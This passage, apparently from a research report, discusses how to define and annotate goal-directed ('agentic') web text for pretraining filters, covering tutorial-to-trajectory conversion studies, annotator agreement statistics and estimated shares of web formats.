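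p(x_t | x₀ … x_{t−1}, g)

When the conversation ended, the model output its final choices. On the web, nobody supplies g, so a language model has to infer it from the offers. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes a system that predicts the negotiating strategy in the next message before generating a reply.

A model trained to imitate negotiators may still negotiate poorly. *Let's Negotiate!* notes that supervised learning only aims to copy average human behaviour, and *Deal or No Deal?* added reinforcement learning to improve its model's results. This is a reason to expect filtering out negotiations to remove less skill, since later training could supply much of it, although the model in *Deal or No Deal?* first learned to bargain from the conversations.

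Persuasion is harder to classify because the persuader acts almost entirely through words. A single fundraising letter would not meet the narrow definition, since it records no choices other than its wording. If a donor says money is tight and the fundraiser switches from asking for £50 to asking for an hour's help, the exchange would meet the definition because it records a change of approach. The definition would also include a phishing conversation in which the sender adapts to the victim's doubts, but not a single phishing email.

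Troubleshooting threads like the router example are the clearest case. One person may have the goal, such as getting a printer to work, while another chooses which tests to run. That shouldn't matter, because a model still has to predict each test from the goal and the earlier results. Many threads end before anyone confirms a solution, so requiring an outcome would exclude many good demonstrations.

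Small talk has purposes too, such as being friendly or filling a silence, but knowing them does little to help predict what is said next. "How was your weekend?" usually gets a short answer and a similar question in return, which a model can predict from convention alone. In the agent-and-device comparison, describing the speaker as a device explains small talk about as well as describing them as an agent.

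A filter built to find stories would miss most of these exchanges. For example, *Temporal Event Knowledge Acquisition via Identifying Narratives* (Yao and Huang, 2018) describes a story detector for news, novels and blogs that rejects paragraphs in which more than 20% of the sentences are questions, exclamations or dialogue. Yao and Huang set this limit because such sentences don't normally describe plot events, but in a negotiation most of the action is in the dialogue.

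### Logs

Some logs record decisions, such as the commands an engineer typed while repairing a server. Others record events that no one chose, such as hourly readings from a temperature sensor. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the entries. An online shop's server automatically records every page a visitor opens, but if someone looks at three kettles, sorts them by price and buys the cheapest, the entries record that person's choices.

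Chess records show how much a model can learn from choices alone. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the website Lichess by players rated below a chosen limit. The models saw the moves and the result, but no rules, ratings or explanations of the players' aims. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers link this to less diversity in its data.

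The models outperformed the players they imitated only when they nearly always played the move they had given the highest probability. Suppose that 100 weak players face the same position, 40 find the best move, and the other 60 split evenly among ten bad ones, with six players choosing each. A model that picks the most popular move will then find the best one every time, although most of the players miss it. Zhang and colleagues proved that ordinary sampling, which would play the best move 40% of the time, can't outperform the best player in their idealised setting. So a model can learn skilled play from a log that states no goal, and imitation doesn't limit it to the average ability of the people it imitates.

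The strongest argument against counting logs as agentic is that most machine-generated entries don't involve anyone's intentions, as Andreas's exception for automated text implies. Some entries still look purposeful. For example, a backup program might fail to reach a server, wait a minute, try again and then switch to another server. Its log shows an obstacle, a change of approach and a success, but a short fixed rule predicts all of it. Under the narrow definition, this log should stay in the corpus, but a log of an AI agent that reads the error message, searches for its cause and edits a settings file should be removed, because no comparably simple rule predicts those steps.

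### Rules for inclusion

In the table below, "include" means that the text counts as agentic, so a filter would remove it.

| Text | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Include if a character makes at least two recorded choices that a goal helps to predict. Exclude summaries of success and stories in which things only happen to people. | Include if any character wants something and acts on it, even in summary. |
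| Conversations | Include negotiation, persuasion or troubleshooting if someone makes at least two moves towards a goal, beyond choices of wording. Exclude small talk. | Include any attempt to get something from another person or solve a problem. Exclude small talk. |
| Logs | Include if the entries record at least two choices by a person or AI agent that a goal helps to predict, even if the log never states the goal. Exclude automatic events. | Also include single purposeful decisions, such as a software change with a stated reason. Exclude automatic events. |

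A single web page can contain some text that counts as agentic under these rules and some that doesn't. Suppose a tenant posts about recovering a deposit by writing to the landlord, then sending photographs of the clean flat, and finally filing a claim in court. The post meets the narrow definition. A reply such as "I wrote to mine and got it back" meets only the broad one, and replies that just offer congratulations meet neither.

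## Do instructions and strategy writing count?

Instructions and strategy writing are the hardest texts to classify because they contain nearly everything a demonstration does but don't show anyone acting. A recipe names a goal and lists in order the actions that lead to it, but nobody in it makes a choice, so it meets neither the narrow definition nor the broad one.

Strategy writing explains how to choose among actions, often without recording any choice. The advice "When you are a rook ahead, exchange pieces" applies to thousands of chess games. It describes part of a policy, a rule for picking an action in any situation, whereas the record of one game shows only what two players did in the positions they reached. A chess manual also describes more of the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for than most stories do. A business plan is closer to a demonstration because it has an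 actor, but the choices are still in the future ("if the Leeds shop loses money for a year, we will close it"). Military treatises often mix general principles with accounts of real campaigns, and some of those accounts are demonstrations.

*Synatra* (Ou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the distinction precise for software that operates websites. A direct demonstration pairs a situation with the action to take in it, written (s_t, a_t). A tutorial only lists steps, a′₁ … a′_n, without tying them to particular situations. For example, it may tell the reader to log in without showing the login page or mentioning that this means typing a username and then a password.

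### The case for keeping them

The main argument for keeping these texts in the corpus is that they contain knowledge about which means produce which results. "To thin the batter, add milk" gives a model much the same information as "milk thins batter", which mentions no goal. Removing the first sentence and keeping the second would change the wording of what the model learns more than its content.

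A non-agentic adviser needs this knowledge too. To assess whether a plan for restoring a damaged database will work, the Scientist AI needs information about the usual steps and what happens when one is missing. Removing procedural text could also weaken reasoning more generally, since Ruis and colleagues have linked procedures in pretraining data to reasoning ability.

Knowing a good method also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which the language model Gemma2 27B had to apply a standard rule for deciding when to try unfamiliar options. Its calculations were correct 89% of the time, but it didn't reliably choose the option they favoured. Gemma2 is an old model, but *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where the models often represented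 the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

### Turning tutorials into demonstrations

The main argument for removing procedural text is that a capable model can cheaply turn it into demonstrations. Ou and colleagues started with 25,000 how-to articles about using computers and phones from the website wikiHow. For each article, a language model invented a specific scenario, translated the steps into clicks and keystrokes, and wrote web pages where those actions could take place. Together with examples built from ordinary web pages, this produced about 100,000 demonstrations at $0.031 each, roughly 3% of the cost of human demonstrations. After training on them, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 6.28% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on realistic websites, up from none before.

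General web text can also be turned into training data for tool use. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled about 250,000 passages from a web corpus and found that around 14% described multi-step operations on an app, website or machine. They had a large model turn such passages into 10,000 conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. Training on these conversations raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, from 28.35% to 44.88% on a test of tool use over several turns.

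Three larger projects trained agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. In *TongUI*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) collected videos and illustrated articles from YouTube, Bilibili, TikTok, wikiHow and Baidu Experience. Software transcribed the narration, and a language model extracted the task and a rough description of each step. An existing agent then used the matching screenshots to supply the reasoning and exact actions. About a third of the material remained after filtering.

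Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video2GUI*, began with the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos. One classifier cut these to about 20 million, and another filtered those by their first minute, leaving 4.16 million. Gemini 3 Pro then identified the tasks, the actions and the reasons for them, and located each action on the screen. The whole process cost about $0.076 per sample.

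In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) used cursor movements to find the parts of desktop and web videos in which someone was using the software, and used GPT-5.5 to infer what that person did. For each action, the pipeline looked for an earlier frame in which the cursor was away from the action's target, because a model could otherwise learn to click wherever the cursor already was.

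The table compares each trained model with the nearest equivalent that did not learn from the converted tutorials.

| Project | Material converted | Trajectories | Test | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TongUI, by Zhang and colleagues | Videos and articles from five sites | About 1 million | Correct steps on unfamiliar websites | 35.5% | 48.1% |
| Video2GUI, by Xiong and colleagues | 4.16 million videos | 12.7 million | Completed tasks on Android phones | 23.3% | 31.9% |
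| T2T, by Xie and colleagues | 16,974 videos | 45,049 | Carrying out a given step on Android | 72.57% | 80.36% |
| T2T, by Xie and colleagues | The same videos | 45,049 | Choosing desktop actions without being told the step | 63.56% | 65.23% |

The TongUI comparison is the least exact because that model also trained on 256,000 other examples. The table compares its 3-billion-parameter version with the same base model trained on an earlier dataset.

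The T2T model improved much more at carrying out instructions than at deciding what to do. Its success rate for scrolling rose from 19% to 65%, while its overall score for choosing actions unaided rose by less than two points. Xie and colleagues did not test whether the model could complete whole tasks in a live environment.

Xiong and colleagues did run live tests. They trained their model on the trajectories first and then on a smaller set of curated examples. When they dropped the objective of predicting whole trajectories but kept the objectives of predicting single actions and finding things on the screen, success on Android fell from 31.9% to 24.1%. That is barely better than using no tutorial data, so most of the benefit on longer tasks apparently came from learning sequences of choices.

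### How far this evidence goes

These projects show that tutorials contain enough information for a capable model to build useful demonstrations. Articles are better evidence about written instructions than videos are, because a screen recording already shows a person clicking through a task. Video2GUI and T2T largely recovered demonstrations that already existed, while the model converting written articles had to add a lot. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the simplest converted conversations raised Qwen3-32B's score only to 32.50%. About three quarters of the total improvement came from a later stage, in which a model made the conversations longer and more complex.

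Easy conversion into a demonstration is also a poor criterion for what counts as agentic. Ou and colleagues had a language model turn randomly sampled web pages into demonstrations by inventing a task, the actions leading up to the page and the next action. If easy conversion were enough, an ordinary product page would count as agentic.

None of this shows that pretraining on instructions alone makes a model goal-directed. The tests supplied the tasks, so they measured how well models pursued goals they were given. The projects also trained models on converted trajectories, usually starting from models that could already follow instructions. In Video2GUI, training on trajectories without the later curated examples lowered the share of Android tasks the model completed from 16.4% to 6.0%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model needed the curated examples to follow complex instructions.

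Unconverted tutorials help less. When Ou and colleagues gave a model the three most relevant tutorials in its prompt, its performance on WebArena improved only marginally. In *TutorialGUI*, Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026) put tutorials in GPT-5.5's prompt, and its success rate on scientific software rose from 19.92% to 24.55%. It reached 40.86% with notes on how the software works and a library of written procedures that an agent had tried out, corrected and extended. The original tutorials often left out steps or assumed that the reader had already set something up. Both experiments put the instructions in the prompt, so they don't show what a model would learn from training on those instructions.

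### Can a model learn to act from instructions alone?

A pretraining filter can't stop anyone from converting tutorials later, because the tutorials will still be on the web. Conversion matters for filtering mainly if a model does something similar during its own training, by learning to carry out instructions it has only read.

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this with short arithmetic programs they had generated, so the models could not have seen them before. Training a model only on a program's code gave it little or no ability to work out the program's results. In another version, the model was first trained on 100 other programs, each with its code and worked examples. It was then trained on only the code for 100 new programs, and it gave the right result for these 37% of the time. After the first stage, training on a program's code was about as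 effective as training on up to 100 worked examples.

The order could also be reversed. A model that first read the code for every program, then saw worked examples for only some, became better at running the others too. This matters for filtering because post-training usually includes demonstrations. If a developer removes every demonstration from the pretraining data but keeps the instructions, post-training might still give the model the ability to act on them. Cook and colleagues warn that instructions in training data could lead to unintended behaviour and call for careful filtering.

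The experiments used code and artificial grammars, and fine-tuned models that had already learned a great deal. Programs also worked better than equivalent descriptions in English, and an arithmetic function is very different from a plan to win an election. Still, the results weaken the case for treating instructions as harmless. That case is stronger for a developer who also keeps demonstrations out of post-training than for one who plans to build an ordinary assistant.

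### Four questions for annotators

Annotators could describe procedural text more usefully by answering four questions than by giving a single yes or no.

- **Is there a stated end?** A title such as "How to descale a kettle" is enough. This question separates instructions from plain description, but nearly all procedural text passes it.
- **Do the steps depend on feedback?** The text should tell the reader to do different things depending on what happens. "If the light is still red, swap the cable" qualifies. "Only administrators can delete accounts" is a condition too, but it's a fixed rule and doesn't respond to the result of a step.
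- **Does the text weigh alternatives?** It should compare at least two actions and give a reason for preferring one. Listing two brands of flour isn't enough.
- **Is there an identified actor?** Someone other than the implied "you" must do something in the text. A name isn't necessary, and "we" or "one of my patients" would do.

The last question determines whether the text could be a demonstration. If there is an actor, the annotator applies the narrow definition as usual. The second and third questions separate fixed steps from guidance on making decisions, which is closer to a policy.

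The table applies the questions to five typical texts. The game guide is for Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) use Othello to study how players learn, because the obvious move, flipping as many discs as possible, can leave a player with fewer options later.

| Text | Typical passage | Stated end? | Depends on feedback? | Weighs alternatives? | Identified actor? | Label |
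|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | "Simmer the sauce for twenty minutes. If it is thin, give it five more." | Yes | Slightly | No | No | Fixed steps |
| Troubleshooting guide | "If a restart doesn't help, swap the cable. If the light is still red, reset the router." | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Decision guidance |
| Game strategy guide | "Don't grab the most discs early on. A move that leaves your opponent few replies is usually better." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Decision guidance |
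| Scientific protocol | "Incubate the plates at 37 °C for 16 hours, then count the colonies." | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Fixed steps |
| Self-help article | "Pick a fixed time to exercise. Maya tried mornings but kept oversleeping, so she switched to lunchtime, and when meetings got in the way she booked a class." | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Maya | Decision guidance containing a demonstration |

Under the narrow definition, a filter would remove only Maya's story. A developer worried about instructions could also remove the decision guidance and still keep recipes and laboratory protocols. But this would remove the troubleshooting guide, which is the kind of text a non-agentic adviser should know.

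Small changes in wording can determine whether a text counts as instructions or a demonstration. A scientific paper's methods section may describe the same procedure as the protocol, but it reports what the researchers did. "We started at 30 °C, but the colonies grew too slowly, so we moved to 37 °C and shortened the incubation" is a demonstration, even though the next laboratory will use it as instructions. Methods sections often don't mention the researchers, so annotators should ask whether the text reports events, whatever its grammatical subject.

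None of the questions covers whether the goal is dangerous, so a guide to manipulating voters and a guide to winning at Othello could get the same answers. Separating them would require a topic filter, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

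## Can people agree on which texts are goal-directed?

Questions like these are useful only if different annotators give the same answers. If they don't, a developer can't tell whether a classifier that disagrees with an annotator has made a mistake. Nobody appears to have measured agreement on whether a text is goal-directed, so the evidence comes from related judgements, such as whether a text contains a story or whether someone acted by choice. People agree on these far more often than chance would predict, but they still disagree a lot.

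### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two annotators read the same 1,000 passages. Each marks 50 as agentic, and 30 of those are the same.

| | B: agentic | B: not agentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: agentic | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A: not agentic | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They give the same label to 960 passages, so their raw agreement is 96%. Nearly all of that agreement is on passages that neither marked. If each had picked 50 passages at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5% of the passages.

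Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is 0.05 · 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.95, or 0.905, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though these labels are only a convention.

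Very different data can produce the same kappa. In an example from MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, two raters agree on 40 of 50 items, and each says yes to 60% of the items. Their raw agreement is only 80%, but the agreement expected by chance is also lower, at 52%, so kappa is again 0.58. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.86. Even the 1,000 passages would leave a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.70, because the annotators together marked only 70 passages.

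Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing ratings and graded scales. Alpha compares the average disagreement between ratings of the same passage, D_o, with the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For yes-or-no labels, every mismatch counts as 1, and alpha in the example is also 0.58. For a five-point scale, researchers often use the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

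### The nearest studies

In *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (Antoniak, Mire and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers marked every event and story in a set of Reddit posts and comments. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) gave the same definitions to seven trained students, who labelled posts and comments from a debating forum. The largest study of web pages in general is *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification* (Egbert, Biber and Davies, 2014), which paid internet users to sort pages by register, the linguists' word for format.

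Two studies are more directly about choices and goals. In *Semantic Proto-Roles*, Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues (2015) turned Dowty's proto-agent properties into questions, such as how likely it was that a participant chose to be involved in an event. Rahimtoroghi and colleagues asked whether the desires in their blog passages were fulfilled. The table also includes the agency ratings that Johnson and colleagues collected for web text.

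| Study | Judgement | Annotators | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antoniak and colleagues | Does the text contain a story? | 2 | 502 posts and comments | κ = 0.66 |
| Antoniak and colleagues | Which words belong to the story? | 2 | The same texts | κ = 0.72 |
| Nabhani and colleagues | Does the text contain a story? | 7 | 620 posts and comments | Fleiss' κ = 0.40 |
| Egbert and colleagues | Which of eight registers is the page? | 4 per page | 48,147 web pages | Fleiss' κ = 0.47 |
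| Reisinger and colleagues | Did the participant choose to be involved, exist beforehand, move, and so on? | 1 compared with 5 others | Pilot sentences with 10 verbs | Average κ = 0.58 |
| Rahimtoroghi and colleagues | Did the stated desire come true? | 3 per passage | 3,680 blog passages | α = 0.63 |
| Johnson and colleagues | How central are perspective, emotion, cognition, change and conflict? | 2 per passage | 122 web passages | Mean α = 0.75 (0.69 to 0.80) |

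The two story studies suggest that a codebook works best for the people who wrote it, although the studies also used different texts. The students' disagreements were systematic. The students fell into two groups, with kappas of 0.50 and 0.61 within them. When Nabhani and colleagues randomly split the texts into two halves, the students ranked in the same order from strictest to most lenient in both. More practice might not remove these disagreements, because each student was applying a consistent standard.

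Agreement also depends on how researchers ask the question. Egbert and colleagues first had raters choose a register from a list, but agreement was low. They switched to a series of simpler questions, such as whether the page had one author or several and whether its main purpose was to narrate events or explain instructions. Even after ten pilot studies, at least three of the four raters agreed on only 69% of pages. Kappa was 0.86 for discussions, 0.51 for narratives and 0.47 for how-to pages. This is probably because raters can recognise a forum thread from its layout, but have to judge a page's purpose to identify the other two.

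The agreement figure from Reisinger and colleagues combines all their questions, so agreement about choice alone could be higher or lower. Their ratings do show that the verb alone can't determine whether something acted by choice. For three sentences in which something kills something else, the annotator rated the likelihood of choice at 5 out of 5 for an assassin, 2 for an untrained woman who killed a client in a botched job, and 1 for an antibody.

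In the study of desires, software had already found phrases such as "wanted to" and "hoped to", so the annotators didn't have to decide whether a goal was present. All three annotators agreed on 75% of the desires labelled fulfilled but only 41% of those labelled unknown. People seem to disagree most about whether a text leaves the outcome open.

The agency ratings have the highest agreement, including an alpha of 0.78 for cognition, the scale that mentions goals. But Johnson and colleagues spent several months calibrating their annotations. A passage can also score high on the cognition scale even if no one in it acts. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement. *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024) had two experts rate 12 narrative elements in 50 stories, and dropped the elements with an alpha below 0.2.

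Agreement would probably be lower on a random sample of the web than in the two studies of stories. Stories made up 47% of the texts in one study and 43% in the other, and kappa falls when a category is rarer, even if annotators are just as careful. For example, two annotators who each independently find 90% of the agentic passages and wrongly mark 5% of the others would have a kappa of 0.72 if half the passages were agentic, but 0.41 if only 5% were.

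### What annotators disagree about

Annotators may disagree when a text only implies a goal. In "Before flying to Spain, she parked her sister's car in the drive and put the lamps on a timer," one may see two precautions against burglars, and another may see two chores. *Legends* (2020) had people look for references to folklore in Reddit threads. When the researchers checked 200 threads afterwards, they found that annotators had often missed references, especially indirect ones, but had marked irrelevant text in fewer than five threads. AgentTrek, a project that turned tutorials into agent data, likewise found that a language model spotted tutorials people had missed. So when only one annotator marks a passage, the others should look at it again.

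*PersonaBank* (2017), a collection of stories annotated with their characters' intentions, didn't measure agreement between annotators because a story has so many interpretations. To filter for goal-directed texts, annotators only have to agree that some goal explains what a character did, even if they disagree about which one.

**Groups and organisations.** Antoniak and colleagues count a group as a character if it is a specific group at a particular time and place. Yao and Huang also allow an organisation as the main character, and the annotator for Reisinger and colleagues consistently treated companies as capable of awareness. A filter should probably include groups and organisations. If an airline cuts its fares and then offers free luggage when a rival matches the cut, a model has to predict both decisions, just as it would if a person had made them. "Investors fled to gold" is different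 because those investors didn't make a decision together.

"Every morning he checks the tide table and picks the most sheltered beach" describes a choice that someone makes habitually, but doesn't record any particular instance of it. Antoniak and colleagues usually exclude repeated events, with exceptions for strongly story-like passages. In one exception, "you" are a new graduate student who reads a paper, runs into more questions and looks for more papers. The passage could be read as a habit, advice or a disguised memoir. Their classifier sometimes mislabeled repeated events as stories, and it missed some stories containing verbs such as "plan" and "decide", which are important clues for an agentic-content filter.

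**Mixed pages.** When Egbert and colleagues' raters disagreed, they often split in the same ways. On 1,786 pages, two raters chose narrative and two chose description, and another 1,623 pages split evenly between narrative and opinion. Readers' comments also made pages hard to classify. *Developing a User-based Method of Web Register Classification* (Egbert and Biber) reports that about a quarter of the pages in the last pilot had them. The researchers at first classified a page as a discussion if comments made up more than half of it, but agreement was low, so they gave comments a separate tick box. Another solution is to first split the page where the register changes, which *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation* (Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala, 2025) does with a classifier.

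Existing rules vary widely in how much of a text must qualify. Yao and Huang start with paragraphs in which at least 60% of the sentences have a simple structure describing what a character did. *Annotating High-Level Structures of Short Stories and Personal Anecdotes* (2017) rejected texts if half or more of the content was not narrative. Antoniak and colleagues have no minimum. They found a story in a question about a calorie calculator because its author mentions searching the internet and the forum without finding an answer. High minimums suit researchers who want clean examples of stories. A filter developer also needs to know about short agentic passages, such as two sentences of problem-solving in a long product page, so annotators should mark where the agentic text is and leave any page-level minimum for later.

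### A draft guideline

This guideline applies the narrow definition. The unit of annotation is a passage of up to about 300 words, which ends at a paragraph break or where the format changes. Annotators can see the text on either side but label only the passage. They answer these questions in order and stop at the first "no":

1. **Does a particular actor do something on a particular occasion?** The actor can be a person, a fictional character, an organisation or an AI agent. Habits, general advice and the implied "you" don't count. If the passage tells the reader how to do something, tick "procedural" and answer the questions for procedural text.
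2. **Does the passage record at least two of the actor's choices, apart from choices of wording?** Underline them. If the passage attributes a goal to someone but records fewer than two choices, tick "depiction".
3. **Can you name a goal that these choices serve?** Write it down in a few words. The passage doesn't have to state it.
4. **How much easier would the choices be to predict for someone who knew the goal?** Compare that person with someone who knows only the situation and any fixed rule or routine the actor follows. Answer from 1 (no easier) to 5 (the choices make little sense without the goal). A score of 3 or more makes the passage a demonstration.

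The text about the woman leaving for Spain passes the first three questions and might score 4 on the last, because borrowing a car just before a flight is odd unless she wants the house to look occupied. The sentence about the man at the beach fails the first question because it describes a habit.

Annotators can answer "unclear" to any question, with a reason, such as missing context or two equally good readings. This option should be separate from the middle of the scale. Reisinger and colleagues used "not enough information" as the midpoint, which makes an average of 3 hard to interpret. They also let annotators mark a question as making no sense for a sentence, which would be useful here for garbled pages.

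Three people should label each passage independently. If only one of them underlines two choices, the other two look at the underlined words and answer again. The majority then decides the label, and a fourth person settles any passage without a majority or leaves it as "unclear". The developer should calculate agreement from the original answers, because the second answers are less independent. The developer should also report accuracy twice, once counting the unclear passages as agentic and once counting them as not agentic.

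Nobody has tested this guideline. The ten pilots that Egbert and colleagues needed suggest that its wording would change a good deal in use.

### How disagreement affects measured accuracy

Mistakes in the gold set, the labelled examples used to test a classifier, can make the classifier look worse than it is. If B's labels were the gold set for the 1,000 passages, A's precision and recall would both be only 60%, because A and B each marked 50 passages and had 30 in common. A classifier as good as A would get the same scores.

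Even a perfect classifier would appear to make mistakes. Suppose that 50 of the passages are truly agentic and that each annotator independently finds a share s of them. Ignoring the very few passages that both would mark by mistake, the two annotators would both mark 50s² passages. They both marked 30, so s is √(30/50), or about 0.77. Measured against either annotator, a perfect classifier would have a precision and recall of about 77%. If the gold set came from a majority vote of three such annotators, the classifier's measured precision would rise to about 87% and its recall to about 99%.

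When agentic text is rare, even a few passages wrongly labeled as agentic can badly distort a classifier's measured recall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages are agentic, and an annotator labels all 100 correctly but also mislabels 1% of the rest, or 99 passages, as agentic. A perfect classifier would then have a measured recall of about 50%, because the 99 mislabeled passages would count as misses. If half the passages were agentic, the same error rate would reduce measured recall only to 99%.

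These calculations assume that annotators make different mistakes. If they all fail to recognize shell logs as goal-directed, they will agree perfectly about them, and a classifier that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the labels are right.

Kappa also doesn't show whether annotators disagree because they are careless or because one is stricter than the other. If a strict annotator marks 30 of the 1,000 passages and a lenient one marks the same 30 plus 40 more, raw agreement is again 96% and kappa is again 0.58. But these two might rank every passage in the same order and differ only over how goal-directed a passage must be to be marked. A classifier that flags the 30 shared passages and 20 of the other 40 would have 60% precision and 100% recall by the strict annotator's labels, but 100% precision and 71% recall by the lenient one's.

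A graded label is better in this situation, because the developer can see the shared order and choose a cut-off later. Nabhani and colleagues found that treating stories as a matter of degree improved prediction compared with yes-or-no labels. Grading doesn't help when annotators disagree about a rule, such as whether companies can be actors. If one annotator rates a passage about an airline's price war 1 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, the same as for a passage that both consider borderline. The developer needs to either settle the rule in the guideline or have annotators tag companies separately, so that the results can be calculated with and without them.

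## How much of the web would each definition remove, and what would the model lose?

Whether companies count as actors affects only a small part of a corpus. The choice of definition matters far more, because the narrowest would remove perhaps less than 1% of web text and the broadest nearly all of it. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the web is agentic under any definition, so these estimates start from researchers' measurements of how much text comes in each format.

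### Shares by format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. The researchers cleaned and deduplicated 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which left 200 billion. They had a large language model sort a sample of pages into 24 formats, then trained a small classifier, part of a tool called WebOrganizer, to imitate the model's choices. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier agreed with it about 92% of the time. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of the tokens, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%. Tutorials, which include recipes, make up 3.6%.

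A separate count gives nearly the same figure for instructions. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used English text from the web collection HPLT 2.0. Its labels follow the CORE scheme, which grew out of the pages that Egbert and colleagues had internet users sort by register. How-to text makes up 100 billion, or 3.5%, of the roughly 2.85 trillion tokens in the nine main registers. Narrative, which covers news and blogs, makes up about 19%, and discussion forums make up 11%. These percentages are approximate because a page can have several labels or none.

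The table uses WebOrganizer's figures. "Measured" means only that the classifier counted the format, not that anyone checked how much of the text is goal-directed.

| What the filter removes | Text counted | Share of tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories only | Shell sessions, agent logs, game records | Probably under 1% | Inferred |
| Creative writing | Stories, novels, poems, song lyrics | 1.9% | Measured |
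| Tutorials | Recipes, DIY guides, online lessons | 3.6% | Measured |
| All mainly procedural formats | Tutorials, customer support, documentation, FAQs | 5.4% | Measured, but some of this text isn't procedural |
| Demonstrations (the narrow definition) | Part of blogs, forums, nonfiction and creative writing | 4% to 14% | Inferred |
| Text written to sell | Product pages, spam and advertisements | 13.7% | Measured |
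| Anyone acting on a goal (the broad definition) | Most of the above formats except instructions and sales text, plus news, interviews, reviews and "about" pages | 30% to 60% | Inferred |
| Any text written to achieve something | Everything except content listings, structured data and truncated pages | About 89% | Inferred |

The inferred figures depend on rough assumptions. WebOrganizer has no format for trajectories, which would mostly fall under documentation (0.6%) or structured data (2.1%). Those formats also contain README files, tables and glossaries. For the narrow definition, the formats most likely to contain demonstrations are blogs, comment sections, professional nonfiction, creative writing and question-and-answer forums, which together make up 40.5% of the corpus. If between a tenth and a third of that text records someone's choices, the filter would remove 4% to 14% of the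 corpus. The formats in the broad row add up to 60%, and the lower figure in that row assumes that half of their text qualifies. Scores from the Dolma corpus can't replace these guesses, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately included extra stories in their sample.

Even the measured figures can be too low, since instructions also appear on pages that aren't tutorials. Xu and colleagues found multi-step operations in 14% of web passages, roughly four times the share of tutorials.

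Prevalence also varies between corpora. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) labelled documents in 104 languages and classed 84% of the Nepali documents as narrative, compared with 25% of the French ones. Much of this narrative is news, which often reports what someone did without recording their choices. The broad definition would therefore remove a far larger share of the Nepali text than of the French, but the difference could be much smaller under the narrow definition.

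Quality filters change the proportions too. Wettig and colleagues applied two common ones to their corpus. The formats most likely to contain demonstrations made up 40.5% of the text before filtering, 37% after FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, and 57% after DCLM-fasttext, which favours text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Developers should measure prevalence after quality filtering, because the model will learn from the filtered text.

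Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, labelled 23.6 billion documents using WebOrganizer's formats and several other categories, one of which marks pages that use the methods of a discipline. The labelling took 512 processors about a week. To get better estimates, a developer could draw a random sample from each format, have people apply the narrow definition to it, and weight the results by each format's share.

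### What happens when the mix of formats changes

A filter can remove a lot of text without making a model worse, and which text it removes matters more than how much. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each. The models averaged 51.6% on nine multiple-choice tests when trained on randomly selected text, and 54.2% when trained on roughly the best 15% of the corpus, as rated by FineWeb-Edu.

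To find a better mix of formats, the researchers trained 512 small models, each with 50 million parameters, on a billion tokens in randomly varied proportions. They fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to predict the best proportions for two tests: MMLU, which consists of exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a description. The predicted mix for HellaSwag raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2% of the text, while the one for MMLU raised them only to 5.3% and used much more academic writing. A mix aimed at both tests contained 20.3% tutorials and cut creative writing from 1.9% to 0.3%.

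When the researchers trained a full-sized model on this combined mix, its HellaSwag score rose from 57.5% to 60.9%. Its score on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects, rose from 71.3% to 74.1%. Its MMLU score rose less, from 30.3% to 31.7%, and its score on SIQA, a test about social situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.4%. All 24 formats changed at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tutorials. HellaSwag and PIQA may also favour tutorials, because HellaSwag takes many of its questions from wikiHow and PIQA's creators drew on Instructables, another how-to site.

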